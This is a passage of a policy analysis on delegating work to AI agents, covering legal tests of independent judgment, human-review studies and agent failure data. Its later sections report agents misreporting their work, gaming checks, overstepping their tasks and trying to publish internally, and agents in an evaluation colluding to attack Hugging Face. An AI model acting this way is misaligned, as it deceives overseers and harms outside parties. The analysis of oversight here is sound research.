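On the same assumption, the two analysts would agree on exempting about 20% of the tasks, and at least one of them would exempt about 40%. An organisation that reserved every task either analyst picked would therefore leave its staff with about twice as many tasks as one that reserved only the tasks both picked. A policy needs a rule for disagreements, and that rule may matter more than the exact definition of judgment.

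#### Whole jobs and single tasks

Rinz also found that about 60% of salaried workers are in occupations whose tasks are either all exempt or all non-exempt. The other 40%, about 25 million people, are in occupations with a mixture. This suggests that an organisation could sort many jobs as a whole and examine individual tasks only in the rest. However, the model's input included the occupation's name with each task, so it may have given all of a lawyer's tasks the same label partly because they were a lawyer's.

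Estimates from 1998 give the classification some support. Labor Department staff judged how likely workers in each occupation were to be exempt. The model marked an average of 87% of tasks exempt in occupations where the staff had put the chance at 90% or more, and about 4% where they had put it at zero. Between those extremes, occupations in the same staff-assigned group often had very different shares of exempt tasks.

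The study doesn't show how reliably people recognise independent judgment, because exemption depends on more than that. Executives are exempt if they manage a department, direct at least two full-time employees and have some say in hiring and firing. The rule for executives doesn't separately require independent judgment. A professional's work must also require advanced knowledge or creative talent. The analysts could have agreed that a task was exempt for entirely different reasons.

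A real ruling also depends on the actual job. One food service manager may resolve complaints by offering whatever seems fair, while another follows a script from head office. O*NET describes both in the same words, so some of the disagreement may have come from missing facts rather than from the rule. An organisation that knows its own jobs could do better than the analysts, but it could also do worse, because its department heads probably won't have read several chapters of a Labor Department handbook, as the analysts had.

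### An index of what agents can do

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, sorted tasks by a different question, namely how much of each one an AI agent could carry out with the technology of October 2026. Their index has four levels:

- **Level 0:** the agent has no meaningful role.
- **Level 1:** a person does the task, and the AI helps at each step.
- **Level 2:** the agent completes substantial parts by itself, but a person must perform at least one essential step or review the work before anyone uses it.
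- **Level 3:** the agent completes the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The levels rate technical ability and don't account for the law. Four separate flags mark reasons a task might need a person. Three cover tasks that require physical presence, depend on personal trust, or involve systems an agent could not normally reach. The fourth, accountability, applies when law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to perform the task or sign for it.

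Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated 18,796 O*NET tasks, one at a time. When they disagreed, the task got the lower of the two levels. This put 47.6% of tasks at level 2 and 2.4% at level 3.

The models chose different levels for 32.5% of tasks, yet their kappa was 0.77. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of one level counts a ninth as much as a gap of three. This weighting suits a four-level scale, but the 0.77 isn't comparable with the 0.53 for the overtime analysts as a result.

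A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from students, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group chose the same level as the models on 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so we can't compare the raters with one another. The most interesting disagreement was at the top of the scale, where the group placed 50 tasks at level 3 and the models placed 42 of those at level 2. Both sides thought an agent could do most of the work, but they disagreed about whether a person still had to check it, which is the most important distinction on the scale for anyone writing a delegation policy.

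The result also depends on which model rates the tasks and what instructions it is given. Sonnet's ratings alone put 35.3% of the time that the world's workers spend on tasks at level 2 or above, while Haiku's put 51.4% there. When Sonnet rated the same task twice, it chose the same level 95% of the time. But when its instructions described it as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it placed at level 2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. An organisation that asks a model to sort its tasks should therefore try several versions of the instructions, since repeating one version will make the answers look more reliable than they are.

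#### Where a person may have to sign

The accountability flag is the part of the index closest to the fourth view. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give its frequency by group of occupations, counting important and frequent tasks more heavily:

| Occupations | Share of work where law, licence or liability requires a person |
|---|---|
| Professionals | 44.8% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 40.0% |
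| Managers | 35.5% |
| Clerical support workers | 10.8% |

These shares must include some work that an agent could largely do but a person has to perform or sign, since the models put 81.8% of managers' work at level 2 or above. A threshold based on an agent's ability would miss that requirement.

The flags are model-generated assessments of the law, though, and the published agreement figures cover only the levels. A hospital could use the flags to list tasks for its lawyers to check, but it shouldn't treat a missing flag as permission to delegate a task.

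### The nurses who were supervisors in some courts

Disputes over nurses have challenged the union-law test more than either study did. The US labour board first decides whether a group of nurses are supervisors. An employer that disagrees can refuse to bargain with their union and take the dispute to a federal appeals court. The judges are supposed to defer to the board's reasonable findings of fact, so they should overrule it less often than they would if they decided the question afresh.

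*National Labor Relations Board v. Attleboro Associates, Ltd* (Greenberg, 1999) concerned charge nurses who oversaw nursing assistants at a nursing home. When an assistant did something wrong, the charge nurse could talk to her or write a formal warning, which went to the director of nursing. The board's regional director decided that the nurses were only reporting misconduct, because the director of nursing reviewed each warning and sometimes investigated. Two of the three judges disagreed. They thought that choosing between a conversation and a formal warning took independent judgment, even though the director of nursing reviewed the warning later. The third judge called the tasks "routine and mundane".

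The board and the court also disagreed about obvious cases. The home said its nurses could suspend an assistant on the spot for flagrant misconduct. The regional director doubted they had this power, but thought using it would take no judgment because the violations were so plain. The same court had rejected that argument a year earlier, holding that a nurse uses independent judgment "however subtle or flagrant the violation". Under the board's later *Oakwood* decision, a choice with only one sensible answer is routine. Locking an account after an unmistakable theft would therefore be routine work for an agent under the board's reasoning, but would involve judgment under the court's.

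Greenberg counted two other appeals courts that had ruled the same way and four that had sided with the board, although nursing homes seemed to be organised similarly across the country. Differences in the evidence explain part of the split. In one of the four cases, the nurses could only give assistants oral reprimands.

*Kentucky River* and *Oakwood* later clarified the test, but they did not end the disputes.

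#### The same facts and the same definition

*Lakeland Health Care Associates, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (Huck, 2012) is the best evidence that people can apply the same test to the same facts and reach different answers. After a hearing with eight witnesses, the board's regional director concluded in a 49-page decision that the nurses at a care home were not supervisors. The appeals court found the material facts undisputed and accepted the board's definition of independent judgment, but decided by two votes to one that the nurses were supervisors.

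The nurses filled in "coaching" forms when nursing assistants broke the rules, and a form for a serious violation led to immediate suspension. The board considered filling in the forms a kind of reporting, but Huck pointed to the home's list of serious violations. Anyone can see that an assistant is asleep on the job, but to find that she has committed "harassment" or damaged property through "negligent conduct", a nurse has to decide what those words cover.

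The dissenting judge, Pryor, relied on Rebecca Ward, a nurse who had worked at the home for ten years. Ward had never suspended anyone, and nobody had told her she could. She had once filled in a form for a minor violation, on her supervisor's instructions. The majority answered that the law concerns the authority nurses have, not how often they use it, and that managers had testified to that authority. So the judges disagreed mainly about which evidence counted. An organisation could have the same argument about an agent if its policy lets the agent reject claims but the logs show that the agent always asks first.

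Huck also compared two earlier rulings on nurses who moved assistants between patients and shifts. The facts were similar, but one appeals court had called these decisions routine. The other could not believe that nobody in a nursing home was using judgment at night and on weekends, when the charge nurses were the most senior people there.

Even within a single court, one ruling can be a poor guide to the next. In June 2012 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed with the board that a group of charge nurses were not supervisors, according to Justia's *Frenchtown Acquisition Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (2012). About a year later it ruled that twelve registered nurses at a home in Tennessee were supervisors because they used their own judgment in disciplining assistants, according to Justia's *GGNSC Springfield LLC v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (2013). The two employers presented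 different evidence, so the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other.

Merritt, dissenting from the Tennessee ruling in *GGNSC Springfield LLC v. National Labor Relations Board*, complained that the majority had stretched the word "discipline" without asking what the definition was for. He wrote that its whole purpose was to establish who is part of management and therefore cannot join a union. An organisation that borrows the definition for its agents would have to state its own purpose, such as protecting customers from unfair refusals.

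Court cases make the tests look less reliable than they are, because easy questions, such as whether a filing clerk is a supervisor, rarely reach court. In Rinz's sample, which was not limited to disputed jobs, the analysts agreed about four times in five. But AI agents are often in the same position as the nurses, who made limited choices and passed them to someone who could overrule them. Experienced officials and judges kept disagreeing about that kind of work.

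### Six tasks under the four views

The disagreements so far have been between people who applied the same test, but an organisation also has to choose between tests. The table applies each test to six tasks. For expected loss, it uses the earlier illustrative figures of an agent that errs 2% of the time and a $3 review that catches half of the errors. In the last task, an agent monitors a hospital's computers and has to decide whether an outage is an emergency. If it is, the hospital calls in extra staff and its wards switch to paper records.

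| Task | Discretion | Expected harm | Independent review | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying invoice data | Agent | Agent, with a check on large invoices | Agent, if a person reviews the figures before payment | Agent |
| Paying a $40 refund under a fixed policy | Agent | Agent | A person reviews each refund, unless applying a fixed rule is not a decision | Agent |
| Granting a $4,000 exception to policy | Person | Agent proposes, person reviews | Agent proposes, person reviews | Agent, if a manager answers for it and can reverse it |
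| Ranking job applicants | Depends on the scoring criteria | Agent, with safeguards and human oversight | Agent, if a person reads every application | Agent ranks, a named person selects |
| Sending $2 million on fixed instructions | Agent | Agent, after a person checks | Agent, after a person checks | Agent, since the treasurer answers for the choice |
| Deciding whether an outage is an emergency | Person | Agent, if waiting is worse than a false alarm | Agent warns, person confirms | A person on duty, or one who set the conditions in advance |

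The overtime rules don't count recording data as independent judgment, so a test based on discretion lets the agent copy figures from any invoice. A test based on harm also considers the amount, because a wrong digit in a $5,000 invoice could cost far more than the $300 at which review breaks even. A copying error costs the company nothing until someone pays the invoice, so checking the figure at the time of payment is soon enough.

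**The refund.** Reviewing a $40 refund costs more than it saves. A strict supporter of independent review would still want a person to look, at least before a refusal, unless they accept how Britain's draft guidance treats fixed rules. All of this assumes that the policy is fixed, such as one that refunds any purchase returned within 30 days, where the agent needs only two dates. If the policy covers goods damaged "through no fault of the customer", the agent has to decide what counts as fault, much as Lakeland's nurses had to decide what counted as negligence.

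Under the discretion view, a person decides exceptions to policy, however accurate the agent is. The harm-based view also requires a person for now, but it would stop requiring one if the agent's error rate fell so far that review was no longer worth its cost. The accountability view is the most lenient about exceptions because money can repair most mistakes. For example, if the agent wrongly refuses a customer, a manager can pay her later.

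The legal tests behind the discretion view give conflicting results for the applicant task. Recommending an applicant would probably count as independent judgment under *Oakwood*, but the TEKsystems recruiters did not meet the overtime test, and the US contractor rules separate screening from selection. The result depends largely on whether the scoring plan only counts years of experience or also requires the agent to rate qualities such as leadership.

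Independently reviewing a ranking takes a lot of work. If 200 people apply and a manager reads only the top ten applications, she has reviewed ten and let the agent reject 190. On the accountability view, she might read fewer if she makes the selection herself and has to defend it. On the harm-based view, the ranking needs the US safeguards for high-impact AI, but nobody can settle exactly how much review is enough without agreeing on how much a wrongful rejection matters.

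The agent has no more discretion over the transfer than a messenger would, but the sum is so large that a $3 review pays for itself unless the agent makes fewer than one error in about 333,000 transfers. The review is also quick, since a colleague only has to compare the account number with the treasurer's instructions. The accountability view has a gap here, because the treasurer can fairly answer for choosing the recipient but not for a digit that the agent changed afterwards, unless the treasurer had a chance to stop the payment.

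In the outage case, a person decides under the discretion view, which follows *Oakwood*, but the agent might decide under the harm-based view. Suppose a false alarm costs the hospital $2,000 in staff time, and waiting for a person to confirm a real emergency does $50,000 of harm. If q is the probability that the emergency is real, waiting costs q × $50,000 on average and acting immediately costs (1 − q) × $2,000, so the agent should act alone whenever q is above about 4%. This assumes that the person would always recognise a false alarm. If they sometimes didn't, the threshold would be lower. A supporter of accountability could accept automatic action if a named official had chosen the conditions beforehand.

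### Which answers a policy can use

A view that allows an organisation to delegate a task does not oblige it to. The organisation can therefore often avoid choosing between the views by following the strictest one, if it can afford the extra work. That makes four of the six results usable almost as they stand:

- The agent may copy invoice data, and a person checks the figures before the company pays.
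- The agent may pay refunds of up to $40 when dates and receipts settle the matter.
- A person decides every exception to policy, after looking at the case and not only at the agent's proposal.
- The agent may send a large transfer after a second person has compared the account number with the instructions.

Only the refund rule is less strict than it could be, and anyone who wants a person to review every decision would reject it. The company could partly address their objection by having a person review refusals.

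Before issuing such rules, the organisation can repeat Rinz's exercise on a small scale. Two employees from different departments independently sort the same 50 tasks and then compare their lists. If they disagree because one of them knew something about the job that the other didn't, the task description needs more detail. If they agree on the facts but still sort a task differently, the rule needs rewriting.

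Ranking applicants isn't ready for a policy until someone has written the scoring plan, decided which criteria an agent may score, and named the person who will read the low-ranked applications. These choices will affect applicants more than the task's label will.

In the outage, following the strictest view could harm patients while the agent waits for an answer. The hospital has to decide in advance which mistake it would rather make. If it told the agent to declare an emergency whenever more than 20 terminals are offline for five minutes, two employees would almost always sort an outage the same way. But they would both classify an outage of three terminals as routine, even if all three were in intensive care.

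## Do human reviewers supply the judgment the rules assume?

For each of those six tasks, at least one of the four views lets the agent do the work because a person will check it. The harm-based view accounts for weak checks through d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Most of the examples so far assume that d is one half. Weak checks are a bigger problem for the third view, since a reviewer who approves everything leaves the decision to the agent.

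Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for following a system's advice against the available evidence. A claims handler shows it if she pays a storm damage claim because the agent recommends it, even though the weather records on her screen show no storm. She makes the opposite mistake if she refuses a valid claim because she distrusts the agent's recommendation to pay. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the broader terms "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A good reviewer avoids both by recognizing which advice is correct and following only that advice.

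People reject good AI advice more often than concerns about automation bias might suggest. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of the overridden advice was correct. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed correct advice, but did not help them tell it from incorrect advice.

### Which errors reviewers catch

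Reviewers find slips much more easily than misjudgments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, though the researchers had chosen the figures to control the errors. Participants judged whether each figure was right. They caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for which figures count, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although the rules appeared on every screen.

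This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human reviewer to supply judgment. Participants missed more than two thirds of the errors in applying a definition to an unclear table. That task is closer to what a claims handler does in the repair-crew case than finding a wrong digit, which software can often do by itself.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This made them miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. An insurer creates the same imbalance in effort if its handlers must explain why they disagree with an agent but can agree with one click. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Attitudes mattered more, as people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected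 more correct figures.

Checking an agent's work can be harder, because the agent returns a finished product that appears to function. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

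Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers notice more.

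Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

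Wrong AI advice can mislead even expert reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, down from 80%.

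Reviewers don't always reject recommendations they doubt, either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

#### A clearer display can raise false confidence

One possible remedy is to show reviewers more clearly what an agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were right, using the old display for half of the tasks and the new one for the rest.

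The new display cut the average time for identifying a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, but with twelve participants that difference is too small to mean much. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

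In an earlier round, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. For example, one agent asked to list every tuna appetizer on a cooking website often failed to scroll down to the appetizer section. A reviewer who reads only what the agent collected is unlikely to notice what the agent missed.

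### When working with AI improves the result

Other studies are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with lawsuits in which the defendant never responds, so the court may rule for the other side by default. In a debt case, someone should still check that the creditor's documents support the claim. An AI assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. With the assistant, reviewers made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance owed.

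The citations may explain why this assistant helped and the browser agent's new display did not. A reviewer can check whether a document gives the right address by following one link, but a link to a page the agent visited cannot show that the agent visited every page it should have.

Doctors also benefit from AI advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked through difficult cases based on real patients. Doctors scored 75% with their usual resources. Those who decided first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, and those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, although the difference was not statistically significant.

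In the trial, the AI improved the doctors' answers, but there was no sign that the doctors improved the AI's. The first result is enough for an organisation that wants its staff to make better decisions. The third view, however, requires reviewers to improve the AI's answers, because it permits delegation on the assumption that a person will correct the agent.

Human reviewers can benefit from good AI advice and may do worse when they reject it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 of their initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 79% of the time, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct, compared with only 32% when they rejected its answer.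 If a hospital had seen the high acceptance rate and told its clinicians to resist the AI more often, it could easily have made their diagnoses worse.

### A low override rate has two explanations

Outside experiments, organisations often know only how many recommendations their staff reject. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence faces, and police officers can change its assessment. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data-protection supervisor, reports that an external audit found officers followed the system's assessment in 95% of cases. Officers could have agreed that often because they checked the assessments and found them accurate, or because they accepted them without checking.

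Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer finds 18 of the errors and rejects nothing else, so her override rate is 1.8%. A colleague who rejects 18 recommendations at random has the same override rate but catches fewer than one error on average.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they think more carefully about a whole plan than about a single command. They may also simply have more preferences about plans.

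To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. For these testers, at least, a low override rate mostly meant that they weren't checking the requests.

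This result calls for some caution because Anthropic published it while announcing an automatic check that replaces manual approval, and because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943.

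Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let their agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. As people gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the work.

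It is harder to tell whether they interrupt at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow or doing too much. When other companies used Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the highly complex ones. Complex work has more steps to approve, so people may supervise it less closely even though its errors are harder to see.

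#### Planting errors that resemble the real ones

Airports have long tested whether their screeners are paying attention. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. The European Union's data-protection supervisor recommends the technique for other kinds of oversight, because people become less vigilant when real failures are rare.

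The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. If an insurer planted only mistyped amounts, its reviewers might catch 80% of them, as participants did in the emissions experiment, and still miss most wrong readings of a policy. The insurer should also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because a handler who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### From Green's critique to the supervisor's paper

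Before most of these experiments, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot do the checking that oversight policies assign to them. Requiring a reviewer can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. Green wanted institutions to review algorithms, with public evaluation and approval before a government starts using them.

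The European Union supervisor's paper draws on Green's work and questions twelve common assumptions. Two concern the technology, namely that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three concern the reviewers, who may not know what to do, may be unable to do it, or may not want what their role requires. The other seven concern how people and systems work together:

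- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Reviewers have the authority to disagree.
- People and machines work better together.
- Reviewers have practical means of overriding the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

Several of the paper's examples involve reviewers who might have seen the problem but had reasons not to act. In Poland, advisers at employment offices could change how an algorithm classified job seekers, but their workloads were heavy and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Australian officials processed automated debt notices for welfare recipients under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one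 that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Planting errors would not reveal this tendency if the reviewers and the company agreed on what counted as an error.

For this reason, many of the paper's proposals apply to the organisation rather than the individual reviewer. Reviewers need enough time for each case, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and assurance that they will not suffer for overriding it. If something goes wrong, the organisation should investigate the whole process before blaming the reviewer. For important decisions, two people can judge a case without knowing each other's answer. Outside auditors should check how far reviewers depend on the system, and the people affected should have an easy way to report mistakes.

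The supervisor also recommends random checks, more often where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, but warns that these checks usually find harm only after it has happened.

Later evidence makes Green's argument more specific. Reviewers who catch 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another are useful but unreliable, so a policy has to say which errors it expects them to find. Some proposed remedies also seem less effective than expected. Doctors who decided before seeing the AI's answer scored no better than those who saw it first, even though deciding first should protect them from its influence. They did 8.9 percentage points worse on final diagnoses and next steps.

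However, that trial was an easy test of the idea because the AI was usually right, so there was little bad influence to guard against. Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion followed the doctor's answer when it received that answer first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to have the person and the agent each answer without seeing the other's answer.

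### Does delegating work erode the skill to review it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but also removes the practice that would prepare them to do so. Many users of AI agents now worry about this problem. To guard against this loss of practice, Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes preserving people's practical abilities one of five conditions for legitimate delegation. The argument is conceptual and includes no data.

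The experiments partly support the assumption that human reviewers have the judgment the rules require. Skilled programmers found more of the coding agent's defects, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners. Frequent use of AI agents did not make people better at checking an agent's work. If reviewers learn to review by doing the work themselves, a company that gives all its junior work to agents may have few competent reviewers in ten years.

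But these studies compared different people at one time, so they show that skill matters for review, not that delegation destroys skill. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve AI users, one of whom described their coding skills as "getting rusty". One person's remark is a good reason to measure the effect, but it is little evidence of it.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so reviewers may not learn from an AI's mistakes. Its experiments simplified medical work to a choice between giving a treatment and not giving it. They also did not specify whether anyone had validated the AI, so participants may have assumed it was reliable.

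An organisation can protect against the loss of skill, even if it does not know how large that loss is, by having staff decide some cases from start to finish without the agent. The blind second decisions used to test reviewers would also help, because they give the officials who make them regular practice on real files. The organisation could then measure any loss of skill in its own staff by checking whether those officials become slower or less accurate over the years.

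### What reviewers can realistically check

The experiments also provide better values for d than a guess of one half. The table shows the results of using these values in the rule for when review pays, again assuming that the agent errs 2% of the time and a review costs $3.

| What the reviewer has to find | Errors caught | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% | $180 |
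| A silent defect in code | 39% | $380 |
| A figure that breaks a rule | 31% | $480 |
| A dangerous command | 13.6% | $1,100 |
| A dangerous command after 50 or more requests | 5% | $3,000 |

These break-even points leave out correct work that reviewers wrongly reject, and some of the reviews would cost more than $3. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on each defect they resolved, which at $60 an hour would cost about $11 and raise the break-even point for code to roughly $1,400.

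Time also limits how much an organisation can delegate. One person can review about 33 pieces of work in six hours at 10.8 minutes each. If the agents produce 200 a day, the organisation needs six full-time reviewers. With only two, the time for each review falls to 3.6 minutes, which may still count as a review under the policy. When an organisation sets a threshold, it should specify how long a proper review takes and how many a person may do in a day. When the agents produce more than that, the extra work has to wait or go through some other safeguard.

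Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation choosing between them would save more by comparing the amount of review than by comparing accuracy.

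The gap between how often reviewers reject plans and how often they reject commands suggests that they may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But approving a plan does not cover what an agent does when the plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. The automatic check stopped it, but a person who had approved only the original plan would have had no chance to object.

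People also defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a reason to give reviewers questions they can settle from a document, such as whether a debtor's address is right.

People are fairly good at checks like comparing the account numbers for the $2 million transfer, but an 18% miss rate for wrong digits would still be far too high for a transfer that large. Software can compare two numbers more reliably, leaving the second person free to check whether the treasurer really sent the instructions.

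Exceptions to policy need a different review process because they depend on the kind of judgment that reviewers most often failed to apply. The manager can read the customer's request and write down her decision before opening the agent's proposal. If the two decisions differ, she has to find out why before the company replies. This takes longer than approving a proposal, so it is practical for ten exceptions a day but not for 200 refunds.

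## Does sorting tasks in advance work for autonomous agents?

If an agent grants an exception by itself, as one step in a longer job, the manager never receives a proposal and so can't write down her own decision before reading it. Most rules for delegation assume that someone has identified the decision beforehand. The legal tests assume this too, and also that instructions limit what a worker does and that a worker who ignores them has something to lose. These assumptions were reasonable for nurses and recruiters, but they are less reasonable for an agent that works alone for hours.

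### An agent with a goal chooses its own steps

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear a backlog of customer complaints by Friday. Whoever sorts the company's tasks would probably call this routine, since most complaints need a standard reply. But the agent also has to decide how long to look into each complaint and what to do about customers who didn't answer a follow-up question. If it closes their complaints, it has made a decision that nobody reviewed when sorting the tasks.

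Longer tasks are more likely to include a choice that a person should make. If one step in a hundred involves such a choice and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a hundred-step task has about a 63% chance.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for this kind of behaviour in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a "delegation failure" when an agent did its work in a way the user had not expected, but not when it simply lacked the ability to solve the problem. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories, which the researchers had arranged in seven groups:

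| Group | Share of reported failures | One kind of failure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working on things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expressing more certainty than the evidence supports |
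| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names to an outsider |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check without doing the work |

In one post, which closely resembles the complaints example, a company measured its agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed. Another user wanted an agent only to advise on a piece of writing, but it started rewriting sections. Answering tickets and giving advice would both pass most tests for delegation.

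The failures most relevant to a delegation threshold are those in which an agent made a decision the user had meant to make. Agents went beyond the intended task in 7.5% of the reported failures, and in 4.2% they took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. In another 11.5% they departed from the expected course, sometimes after the user had approved a plan.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Reddit users tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and many of the posts concern programming. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples of the failures and asked which they had encountered. Their answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. The same users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they considered an agent taking consequential steps without asking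 to be both serious and easy to miss. An organisation that builds its list of reserved tasks from problems its staff have noticed may therefore overlook some of the most serious ones.

Human workers also choose their own steps. US outsourcing rules, for example, let contractors decide how to do their work and reserve only certain decisions for officials. An organisation could likewise sort an agent's actions instead of its assignments. There may be thousands of ways to plan the work on the backlog, but the agent can affect customers only by sending a message, changing a record or moving money. The company controls the tools for each of these, so it can let the agent plan freely and require approval before the agent closes a complaint that the customer still considers open.

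This works less well if the agent has a general tool, such as a web browser logged in to the company's accounts. A click can open a page or cancel an order, and software that monitors only clicks cannot easily distinguish the two.

### Instructions do not reliably control an agent

In *Oakwood*, the labour board could classify a nurse's decision as routine when instructions dictated it. That reasoning fails for an agent that sometimes disregards its instructions.

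In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills in an evaluation where each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those who joined recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an unsolvable task by mistake.

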